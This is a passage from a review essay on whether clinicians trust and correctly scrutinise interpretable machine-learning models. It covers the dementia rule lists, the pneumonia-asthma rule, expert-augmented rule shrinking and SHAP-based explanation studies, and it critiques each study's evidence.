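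So the neurologists objected to particular conditions in the rules. Every sheet they read contained rules, and the two kinds of list were within 10% of each other in length, so neither a general dislike of rules nor average accuracy can explain why one kind scored higher. However, the study doesn't show that neurologists like rules, because it gave them nothing to compare them with. Pazzani and colleagues say that logistic regression is too complex for a practitioner to follow, but they did not show the two neurologists a regression model.

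Even with the constraint, the independent neurologist gave the corrected lists an average rating of 2.38 out of 10, which is closer to refusal than to acceptance. Neither neurologist used a list on a patient, so the study measured how much they said they trusted the lists, not whether they would rely on them.

The low ratings were reasonable. The 90.6% was measured on patients from the same registry that FOCL had learned from. A condition that got into a rule through a few lucky guesses may fail in another clinic, and a neurologist who distrusts it is drawing on knowledge from many more patients than the 200 behind each list. If two lists are equally accurate on the available data, it makes sense to reject the one that contradicts everything known about the test.

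*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), by the same three researchers, tested learned rules for dementia screening and for assessing the risk of mental retardation, now called intellectual disability. Experts again rated how willing they would be to use the rules in practice. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and the experts were on average more willing to use them. This makes it less likely that the 1997 result came from a peculiarity of memory tests, although the same team used the same method in both studies. According to Pazzani's slides, experts would also rather have a program revise their own rules than write new ones.

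### The same constraint in a prostate-cancer model

More data and newer methods have not removed the problem. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer to predict ten-year survival. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not to rise, as cancer stage increases. Neither an XGBoost model nor a neural network followed that pattern. They also estimated different effects of stage, although they were trained on the same data.

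Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians, asking how an increase in each input would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. Where most of them agreed on a direction, the researchers discussed the input further with their main clinical collaborator. They ended up with nine inputs that could only lower predicted survival as they increased, including age, other illnesses, several measures of stage and the level of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use as a marker of prostate cancer. They then trained XGBoost with and without these constraints.

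Trained on 68,345 patients, both versions had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that 77% of the time each predicted a higher chance of survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen non-survivor. With training sets of only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained version did better. This fits the argument Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich make in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2005) that a learner with few cases needs prior knowledge to narrow down the possible models. Reversing the constraints made predictions significantly worse at every training-set size tested.

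These results agree with the dementia study on accuracy but not fully on the cause. Small samples cannot be the whole reason, because the model trained on 68,345 patients still broke the expected patterns, even at values that many patients shared. Vallon and colleagues suggest underspecification, which means that the same training procedure can produce many models that predict equally well but behave differently. The tie between equally informative conditions is a smaller example of the same problem. Vallon and colleagues also mention data errors as a possible cause.

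The clinicians' response was much less clear than in the 1990s. Six clinicians each compared the two versions for 36 patients, making 216 comparisons in all. For each patient, they saw two SHAP bar charts side by side, each showing the five inputs that mattered most to one version, and chose the one they thought showed the better prediction. They had watched a ten-minute training video and answered questions to check that they could read the charts, but nobody had told them how the versions differed.

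Clinicians chose the constrained version 47.7% of the time (95% CI 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with chance. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 2.62 when they chose the constrained version and 2.65 when they chose the other. Vallon and colleagues put these figures in an appendix and instead emphasise that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained version when the two sets of SHAP scores were further apart (p = 0.031). Each extra unit of distance raised the odds of choosing it by about a third. This is some evidence that clinicians can notice large differences, but because the overall rate was below half, it also means that they tended to choose the unconstrained version when the differences were small.

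The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. The neurologists rated a general screening procedure, while the cancer specialists chose between two accounts of one patient, and only one specialist saw each patient. But the form of the explanation probably affects whether clinicians notice a model's faults. Anyone who reads a rule that counts not knowing the date towards "normal" can see what is wrong with it. A monotonicity constraint governs how a prediction changes as an input such as PSA level rises, but a SHAP bar for a patient's PSA level doesn't show what the model would have predicted at a higher level. Vallon and colleagues concede that the SHAP charts might not fully capture the differences between the models. They had found the faults themselves with charts that plot the average prediction at each value of an input, and the six clinicians did not see those charts when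 they made their choices.

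## The pneumonia rule: when doctors were right to refuse

A rule about pneumonia and asthma, learned in the same decade as the dementia rules, described a real pattern in hospital records. It would have kept predicting correctly as long as hospitals treated patients the same way. It was dangerous because the researchers wanted to use the predictions to change that treatment.

### A true pattern in the wrong patients

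The rule came from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in which doctors and computer scientists looked for pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home with antibiotics. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. The records came from 78 American hospitals and contained 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood results and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died.

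The eight models were almost equally accurate, with error rates within one percentage point of each other at every cut-off the researchers tried. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One program generated a large collection of rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and the blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, the risk is low". A second program then chose a subset, with a heavy penalty for labelling as low risk a patient who later died. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the system took a vote in which stronger rules counted for more. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low risk to die. One set of rules met this target.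 It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the learned rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Neither of the 1990s papers prints this rule, so the story relies on an account published two decades later, although Caruana had worked on the original project. His team's explanation is that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than patients in general.

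Suppose, using made-up figures, that 6% of asthma patients die after intensive care but 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die in hospital and 13% would die at home. The records contain only the hospital death rates, 6% and 11%, so a model trained on them correctly learns that asthma patients die less often. But a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the death rates at home, 25% and 13%.

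Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They needed this assumption because all their patients had been in hospital, but it fails for patients with asthma. A trial that sent patients home at random would have given better data, but it would have been unethical. Testing the models on new patients from the same hospitals couldn't reveal the problem, since those patients had received the same care. The records also couldn't show that asthma patients would do worse at home, so someone with medical knowledge had to supply that claim.

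### Why the neural network stayed out of use

A neural network was the project's most accurate model, which made it a strong candidate for a clinical trial. But it contained about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues had already noted that it was hard to see what such a network had learned or to correct it with medical knowledge. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, a network trained on the same records must have found it too.

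The team knew several ways to repair this fault, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they worried about faults they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The team therefore proceeded only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could correct it by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive number. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) argued that no model, however accurate, is safe for patients until an expert can understand and edit it.

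Caruana and colleagues don't record who on the team made the decision. Nobody asked the project's doctors to rate their trust, whereas Pazzani and colleagues did ask the two neurologists. The case is an example of good reasoning about a model, but it doesn't show how often clinicians reason this well.

The refusal also cost less accuracy than the usual telling suggests. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the project's two data sets. These figures match the results of Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, who used 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.774 there when trained on 1,601 patients but 0.828 when trained on only 1,200, so something had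 gone wrong with it, possibly the way the researchers chose its inputs. The rule learner scored 0.851 with just 35 rules, which was not significantly different from the best network's 0.863. (None of the 35 rules used asthma, so the asthma rule probably came from the larger data set.)

The same 2005 paper, however, argues that even small gains in accuracy matter for a common disease. Its best network would have admitted 43% of the test patients, while doctors admitted 59%. The researchers estimated that this reduction would save American healthcare about $1.5 billion a year. Of the 394 patients the network would have treated at home, only five had a bad outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of those 394 in hospital, and the estimate assumes that these patients would have done equally well at home, the same assumption that fails for asthma.

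### The same fault in a graph

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. If *p* is the predicted probability of death, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each *f* can be drawn as a curve or a two-way chart. The pneumonia model had 56 of them, 46 for single inputs and ten for pairs. An input raises the predicted risk where its curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below zero. These graphs are the model itself, not a post-hoc explanation of it. The additive model was no less accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

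The asthma graph sloped downwards, so the model had again learned that asthma lowers the risk. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not change the average prediction, because every graph is centred on zero. Retraining the model without the asthma input would be less safe, because the model might learn part of the same pattern from related inputs.

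Two other graphs looked wrong in the same way. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, although its rules and regression were both readable. The heart rate graph exposed a gap in the records, which had no rates between 40 and 120 because the database had stored every normal or missing value as zero.

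On this data set, the graphs exposed the asthma fault as clearly as the rule did, and they led to suspicions that the rules had not raised. One reason may be that there were so many rules. The rule learner produced 738 candidates and selected sets averaging 204, so someone had to find the asthma rule among hundreds of others and then judge how much its vote counted. The additive model shows the effect of asthma on its own in one place. However, the researchers who read these graphs had built the model and already knew about the asthma problem. They did not test whether a doctor on a ward would spot it.

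A list of the inputs that most affected one patient's score is a weaker check on a model than the full set of graphs. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict hospital readmission, and for each of three patients they showed the six inputs that raised the risk most. In that format, a pneumonia model's asthma score would never appear, because it lowers the predicted risk. A SHAP chart that includes negative scores could show it, but only for a patient with asthma, and only if the score is large enough to make the list.

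### Asking clinicians without showing them the answer

Somebody found the asthma fault by happening to read the right rule. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) made the search for such faults systematic. The study used the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008 to predict death in hospital from 17 inputs. A program called RuleFit grew many small decision trees and turned every path through a tree into a rule. A regression then kept the useful rules, 126 in all, and gave each one a weight.

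Fifteen clinicians at the University of California San Francisco judged all 126 rules, which took them 41 minutes on average. For each rule, they saw the typical value and range of each measurement for the patients who satisfied it, next to the same figures for all patients. They then rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale from much lower to much higher than average. Nobody told them how many of the patients had died, so they couldn't simply agree with the data.

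Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, then subtracted one rank from the other. The groups that clinicians considered riskier generally had higher death rates, but the largest gap between a rule's two ranks was 49 places. The researchers then investigated the twelve rules with the widest gaps, six in each direction.

| Patients described by the rule | Clinicians' estimate of risk | Explanation the researchers reached |
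|---|---|---|
| Low coma score | Too high | The database gave the lowest score to patients with a breathing tube |
| About 74 or older, otherwise fairly stable | Too high | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High blood urea or bilirubin | Too low | Clinicians underestimated these results |
| High blood-oxygen ratio | Too low | Missing values hid who had a breathing tube |

The coma score measures how well a patient responds, and a very low score normally means the patient is gravely ill. But patients with a breathing tube often could not be assessed, and they were recorded with the lowest score. When the researchers recovered the missing information from a newer release of the database, they found that 28% of patients with a low score and no tube had died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube. The clinicians were right about coma, but the recorded score did not always measure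 it.

The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a high ratio is a good sign. It was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of whom had no breathing tube, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. A rule that required a ratio above 336.67 therefore excluded all of these patients and left a group in which most had a tube. Above that cutoff, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The clinicians rated the risk as low because they read the ratio as a measure of lung function, while the model was using it to detect breathing tubes. Both the clinicians and Gennatas's random forest relied on this ratio more than on any other input, so a ranked list of important features would have made them appear to agree.

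### What happened when the model lost its disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could improve the model. In one version they deleted the rules with the largest gaps. In another they kept every rule but shrank the weights of the disputed ones, multiplying the usual penalty on the weight of rule *k* by

$$1 + \gamma\,\frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k + 4s_{\max}}$$

Here Δ*ₖ* is the gap between the two rankings, *sₖ* is how much the clinicians' ratings of that rule varied, and *s*ₘₐₓ is the largest variation for any rule. The researchers choose γ, which sets how much the clinicians' opinion counts. A rule loses slightly less weight if the clinicians disagreed among themselves about it.

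Removing disputed rules made predictions worse on held-out patients from the same database, but better on the same patients after the database's owners had recoded the measurements, and on new patients whom the hospital treated between 2008 and 2012. Shrinking the disputed rules' weights gave similar results. Models limited to the less disputed rules reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. Performance fell again when models kept only the 53 least disputed rules.

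The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001 for AUC), but the ten training samples behind that figure overlapped, so the p-value overstates the certainty. All the patients also came from one hospital. The experiment still shows that the standard test on held-out patients can favour a faulty rule, as it would have favoured the asthma rule. With enough data, a developer who used only that test to decide how much weight to give the clinicians would give them no weight at all.

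Shrinking disputed rules penalizes them equally whether the rule or the clinicians are wrong. The clinicians underestimated the risk from high urea and bilirubin, which earlier studies had already linked to death, and the method weakens those rules too. It would also weaken a rule that recorded a real discovery. A disagreement is therefore a better reason to investigate a rule than to delete it, and a rule is easy to investigate because it defines a group of patients. The researchers could pull those patients' records, split them by whether the patient had a breathing tube, and compare the death rates. A SHAP score for one patient doesn't define such a group, although a graph from an additive model does.

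Investigating a disagreement may not settle who was right. Gennatas and colleagues say the clinicians overestimated the danger of old age, but doctors may send only the fitter patients over 80 to intensive care. If so, the clinicians could be right about old people in general. None of the twelve disagreements led to a clear medical discovery. The asthma rule may have come closer to one, although it was dangerous as a guide to admission. It suggests that intensive care was saving the lives of pneumonia patients with asthma, but researchers would need a different kind of study to confirm this.

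## Intensive-care and emergency clinicians: checking the model against their own judgement

When clinicians and rules disagreed, Gennatas and colleagues could check thousands of patient records to find out why, but a doctor who disagrees with an intensive-care alarm has only one patient and a few minutes. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians about that situation for *What Clinicians Want*. The clinicians said they wanted to know which measurements drove a prediction so that they could compare the model's decision with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed.

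### Ten interviews in Toronto

The interviews took place at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. Six of the clinicians worked in intensive care and four in emergency medicine. Half had finished their specialist training, and most already knew something about machine learning in medicine.

Each clinician imagined using a new tool. In the intensive-care scenario, the tool sounded an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the emergency scenario, it ranked incoming patients by urgency and put someone who looked generally well in a high-risk category. Both scenarios start with a mismatch between the tool's output and the clinician's judgement, so disagreement unsurprisingly featured in the answers. The interviews are better evidence about what clinicians want when a model surprises them than about what they want in routine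 use.

A junior intensive-care doctor said they would give a bare number less weight in a decision than a number whose meaning they understood. A senior emergency clinician said that if the model departed from the current protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous". Clinicians wanted to know what was driving a prediction so they could decide whether to order more tests, return to the bedside or intervene. They also expected to have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The statement about comparing the model with their own judgement is the researchers' summary, and the printed quotations are consistent with it but not equivalent to it.

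The study is poor evidence on whether clinicians prefer lists or rules, because there is no sign that anyone showed them a rule. The published interview guide has seven additional questions, none of them about rules. Two are about the measurements that most influenced the model, one is about similar patients, and one is about the model's confidence in its prediction. The other three are about what clinicians rely on now, what would make them confident, and which of the options they would find most useful. Tonekaboni and colleagues mention rule-based models only in their own discussion, and they class Anchors as a feature-importance method. The interviews do suggest that clinicians short of time prefer seeing influential measurements to seeing examples of similar patients.

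One experiment on sore throats comes a little closer to comparing the two forms of explanation. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that average trust was 4.95 for the Centor score, a points rule that doctors already know, and 4.62 for a display of feature contributions. But doctors' familiarity with the Centor score could explain this small difference, and the computer's recommendations were always correct.

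### How the comparison works at the bedside

To compare the model's judgement with her own, the cardiologist in the invented heart-failure example first examines the patient and estimates the risk of death at 0.40. Neither kind of explanation helps with this step. It is better if she hasn't seen one yet, because afterwards she may not be able to separate her own reasons from the model's. This step is easy to skip when an alarm arrives with an explanation.

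She then reads the explanation for the model's prediction of 0.90. The list gives the scores for NT-proBNP (+0.50) and creatinine (+0.20), and the rule gives a cut-off for each. Hospital protocols often use cut-offs too, so a rule might suit the emergency clinician who worried about departures from protocol, although nobody tested this.

Next she looks for a mismatch. Suppose her own estimate was low partly because the patient's blood pressure was good. A complete list would show blood pressure with a score of zero, so she would know it had not moved the prediction. A chart of only the top few inputs would leave her unsure whether it had. The rule doesn't mention blood pressure either, but she can conclude only that the model's label almost always stays the same without it, and blood pressure could still have lowered the predicted risk.

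Finally, she has to decide whether the model used information she missed or lacked information she has. If the NT-proBNP result arrived after she examined the patient, either explanation would direct her to it. But she may know that the creatinine was high only because the patient was dehydrated, and that a repeat test is normal. She can't correct the prediction by subtracting creatinine's 0.20 to get 0.70. The model's average prediction for a patient with high NT-proBNP and unknown creatinine is 0.60, so its prediction with a normal creatinine must be lower still. The rule doesn't help either, because the patient no longer meets its conditions. With both forms of explanation, she has to enter the new result and run the model again.

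### Doctors trusted explanations that looked right

This comparison assumes that the explanation describes the model. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether people care if it does. They separated faithfulness, how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, from alignment, how well it matches what people already know about the subject.

They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors from two Boston hospitals. In the medical task, participants decided whether each of four chest X-rays showed pneumonia in one lobe of the lung or a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. They then saw a highlighted area that supposedly explained a model's answer, with a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The score was the share of slightly altered images for which a simple model built from the explanation gave the same output as the real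 one. The researchers made up the highlighting and the scores so that each combination of high or low faithfulness and good or bad alignment appeared once. They told participants that each image came from a different model and that every model was 97% accurate. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend).

Two further tasks used butterflies. In one, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, how to tell male monarchs from females, so that the students became the experts. The table shows how many points alignment and faithfulness added to the average rating.

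| Participants and task | Alignment, when faithfulness was high / low | Faithfulness, when alignment was good / bad |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.09 |
| Students taught about butterflies | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| Doctors not taught about butterflies | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople tend to base their trust on faithfulness and experts on alignment. The evidence about experts is strong, since all four alignment effects for the doctors with X-rays and the taught students were statistically significant, even after correction for 36 tests. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is 0.0014. It also gives identical test statistics for the doctors' X-ray ratings and their ratings in the third task, although the averages differ, so one set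 is probably a copying error.) The evidence about laypeople is weaker, since none of the students' X-ray results was significant and the only significant effect of faithfulness came from doctors judging butterflies they knew nothing about.

The pattern seems to come from knowing the subject, and a few minutes of teaching were enough to produce it in students. Doctors didn't completely ignore faithfulness. When the highlighted area was medically right, faithfulness added 0.82 points, though this effect narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.0026).

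The 1.11-point difference is the most worrying figure in the table. When the faithfulness score is very low, the highlighting reflects almost nothing of how the model works, yet doctors still rated the model that much higher if the highlighting was in the right place. One doctor wrote that the match between the heat map and the diagnosis was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

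*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a dermatologist can find a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole and assume that the model used it, although the highlighting shows only which area affected the model's output. Similarly, a ranked list would not have shown the clinicians in the study by Gennatas and colleagues why the model used the blood-oxygen ratio.

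Nobody has shown that doctors treat lists and rules the way they treat these images. But an anchor's precision also measures faithfulness, and software usually prints it beside the rule. If the X-ray result also holds for rules, doctors may pay less attention to that number than to whether the rule's conditions make medical sense.

### Overlapping reasons in trauma care

If clinicians judge a model by comparing its reasons with their own, they should trust it more when the reasons match. In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) measured both the match and the trust. The model they used is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which every link has probabilities attached. It predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot, using facts available within ten minutes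 of the patient's arrival.

To explain a prediction, the program removes one fact at a time and measures how far the prediction moves. It uses the Hellinger distance

$$D_H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

where the *pᵢ* are the probabilities of each outcome given all the facts and the *qᵢ* are the probabilities without the fact in question. In the paper's example, removing one fact lowers a probability of 0.20 to 0.11, a distance of about 0.09. Removing another lowers it only to 0.19, a distance of about 0.01. This takes much less computation than SHAP, but it can miss facts that duplicate each other. If either of two injuries would be enough for the prediction, removing just one of them changes nothing.

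Clinicians saw the result as a written feature-importance explanation. For one patient, the factors supporting a raised risk were, in order, fluids given before arrival, a low coma score, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. The factors against were a systolic blood pressure of 168, no long-bone fracture and low lactate. Two further levels of text described how these factors affected blood flow to the tissues and the severity of the injuries.

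Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real cases and ranked the available facts by importance. They then saw the model's prediction for each case, with an explanation for half of the cases. In 71% of the 160 responses, the explanation included at least half of the facts the clinician had named. Kyrimi and colleagues take this as a sign of similar reasoning, but the test was easy to pass because the program kept lowering its threshold until it had included at least half of the available facts, and extra facts didn't count against it. If the program picked five facts out of ten at random, it would include at least two of the four facts a clinician had named 74% of the time, or at least two of three 50% of the time.

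Clinicians' trust, rated on a seven-point scale, was no higher with the explanation than without it (p = 0.82). The researchers didn't test whether clinicians trusted the model more when more of the reasons matched, so this result doesn't refute the idea that matching reasons build trust. They had also chosen only cases that the model got right, and the predictions almost always agreed with what the clinicians expected, so there was little disagreement for an explanation to resolve. One clinician commented that the model was "reassuring when agrees with my prediction".

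The explanations may still have changed some judgements. For patients whose blood did fail to clot, clinicians estimated a higher risk when they had seen an explanation than when they had seen only the prediction (p = 0.048). Their estimates for the other patients did not improve, and what they planned to do next did not change. The effect is only just significant and was one of several that the researchers tested.

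Another clinician asked whether a lactate of 4.5 would count against a clotting problem and 4.6 in favour of it. The explanation gave no cut-off. A rule would have included one, but it might also have confirmed the clinician's suspicion that the model used an arbitrary one.

### Two explanations for the same alarm

The comparison becomes more complicated when different methods explain the same prediction differently. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, published in *JMIR Human Factors*. They showed the clinicians a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two lists, from different methods, of the three factors that had contributed most to the warning.

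For one patient, the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second. For the other patient, it was on both lists but at different ranks. All the warnings were correct.

The disagreement didn't bother clinicians much, as long as the warning was accurate. A senior doctor compared it to ordinary medicine, where different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Six of the 14 said that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations.

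Yet 12 of the 14 also linked trust to how well the tool matched their own understanding of the patient. These answers are compatible if clinicians use an explanation mainly as a suggestion about where to look. Two lists can then point to different measurements and both still be useful, just as two colleagues' suggestions can. But a clinician who uses a list this way learns little about the model, because at least one of the two lists may describe it badly. A senior neonatal doctor also judged an explanation by its match with their own understanding, preferring one method because "it fits with my ground truth".

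Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians start using a tool and less once they have seen it perform well. The researchers interviewed each clinician once and did not follow them over time, so this conclusion rests on what clinicians expected to happen. Clinicians' tolerance for conflicting explanations is also untested for false alarms, when they would most need to know which explanation to believe.

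### When agreement is evidence

A doctor who trusts a model because its reasons match hers may trust it for agreeing with her, whether or not she is right. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* describes doctors who felt comfortable with a psychiatric decision-support system partly because, one said, they were "never surprised" by its recommendations. Cardiologists have also named agreement as a reason for trust. But a system that never surprises doctors will rarely correct them, and Dutch clinicians have themselves raised this danger as confirmation bias.

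Agreement is still good evidence that an answer is right if the doctor and the model reach their answers separately. Suppose each is right about 80% of patients on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right for 64% of patients and both wrong for 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. Their mistakes become more alike when the doctor reads the model's reasons before forming her own view, or when a developer keeps adjusting the model until its explanations please doctors.

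The trauma study and the Australian interviews can't show which situation clinicians are in, because every prediction in them was correct. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a less reassuring study that included wrong predictions, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop includes the effect of the biased predictions themselves, so it doesn't show that the explanations reduced accuracy further. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation in earlier experiments changed how much weight clinicians gave to a model's advice, but did not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

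Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested 23 health professionals with a model that advises whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19. Participants judged ten invented patients, five with only the model's recommendation and five with a SHAP bar chart and a plot of earlier patients as well. In each set, the model wrongly recommended sending one patient home, because it considers only the severity of Covid-19 and ignores emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. A SHAP chart covers only the inputs a model has, so participants had to notice for themselves that the model did not account for the emergency.

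Explanations made no significant difference to trust, satisfaction or understanding. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations increased confirmation bias and over-reliance in some participants, but also reduced automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's advice uncritically. With 23 participants and two wrong recommendations, the study is too small to show which effect is larger. A scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found reports of over-reliance, confirmation bias or automation bias in 10 of 57 studies, though the other 47 may not have looked for them.

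Clinicians can disagree with a model and still trust it. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, observed 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians using a system that showed a patient's risk over time, a ranked list of risk factors and a written recommendation. The clinicians checked the list against their own view of the patient. When the model's reasons differed from theirs but the evidence was plausible, they often reconsidered the case without losing trust in the model. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more than junior ones did, looking for weaknesses in the model's reasoning.

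The comparison is supposed to work this way, but diagnoses were about as accurate with the system as in the baseline condition. Clinicians were significantly more confident with the system (p = 0.018).

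## Three small comparisons: child health, Covid-19 admissions and Dutch interviews

Most of the clinicians in the intensive-care and emergency studies never saw a rule, so they could not compare it with feature scores. Researchers in the Netherlands and Italy have shown clinicians both feature scores and rules, in three studies with 27 participants in total. The rule was a hand-written sentence in one study, a path through a small decision tree in another, and a set of weighted rules that itself made the prediction in the third. None of them used a single anchor, the type of rule that heart-failure specialists later judged in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026). Researchers asked for a preference in two of the three studies, and clinicians leaned towards the list of scores, mainly because they could read it quickly.

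### Paediatricians and twelve mock-up screens

Before anyone built a diagnostic program, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, wanted to know what it should show doctors. They recruited six Dutch paediatricians with an average of 18.6 years of experience, none of whom were familiar with decision-support software. The paediatricians read the file of a fictional seven-year-old girl, which contained notes from a conversation with her and her mother, as well as three questionnaires that her mother and teacher had filled in. All six thought she probably had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

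In the first session, the paediatricians rated how important it would be to get each of 20 kinds of information from the program, first imagining that it had also suggested ADHD and then that it had found nothing abnormal. In both situations, everyone gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to seven kinds, including the evidence for the diagnosis, the evidence against it, the program's certainty and its performance on similar patients. A list with positive and negative scores supplies the evidence for and against. A rule with thresholds shows why the program chose this diagnosis over another and at what value of a measurement its answer would have changed, and neither of those was among the seven. The likely diagnosis if one finding had been different, which a counterfactual gives, had a median rating of 3 or lower in at least one of the situations.

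The paediatricians wanted much the same information whether or not the program agreed with them, while the clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed had stressed cases where a program disagreed with them. These findings are compatible because doctors may want the same list in both cases but read it more carefully when the program's answer surprises them.

For the second session, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues designed twelve screens and printed them in a booklet. One showed the evidence as coloured bars, with the totals for and against ADHD at the top and the individual findings underneath. Another let the doctor pick a rival diagnosis and gave a rule explaining why the program chose ADHD instead. The child's value appeared in brackets after each threshold, so the doctor could see how far the child exceeded it. A counterfactual screen gave the diagnosis that would follow if a finding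 changed. The designers made up all of this content, and there was no model to check the rule against.

The same six paediatricians rated their agreement with six statements about each screen. All of them agreed that the bars helped them understand how the system worked. Not all of them agreed that the rule and counterfactual screens did, and one found the counterfactual screen hard to understand. The statement about trust was that the screen "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the system". The paediatricians gave their highest ratings on this statement to a chart of similar patients and a table of the program's past successes and failures, ahead of the bars, the rule and the counterfactual.

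These ratings do not measure an effect on trust or understanding. The paediatricians made no decisions with the screens, and there was no comparison group without explanations. The trust statement was also about whether a doctor feels able to judge the program, so someone could strongly agree with it while trusting the program very little. It received more neutral answers than any other statement, and Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suspect that the paediatricians found it hard to assess. They conclude that such explanations reduce the risk of over-reliance, but concede in their discussion that opinions cannot establish such effects. The study is better evidence of what experienced doctors ask for. They rated a program's track record above an account of its reasons for deciding when to trust it.

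### A decision tree grown around one patient

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, used real patients and a working model. The model predicts whether a patient arriving at the emergency department with Covid-19 needs to be admitted or can go home. Like XGBoost, it combines many small decision trees. Its inputs are age, sex, breathing problems, other illnesses, two blood tests and five scores that another program extracts from the chest X-ray. The patients and the ten clinicians all came from the San Matteo hospital in Pavia, in northern Italy. Five clinicians specialised in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases.

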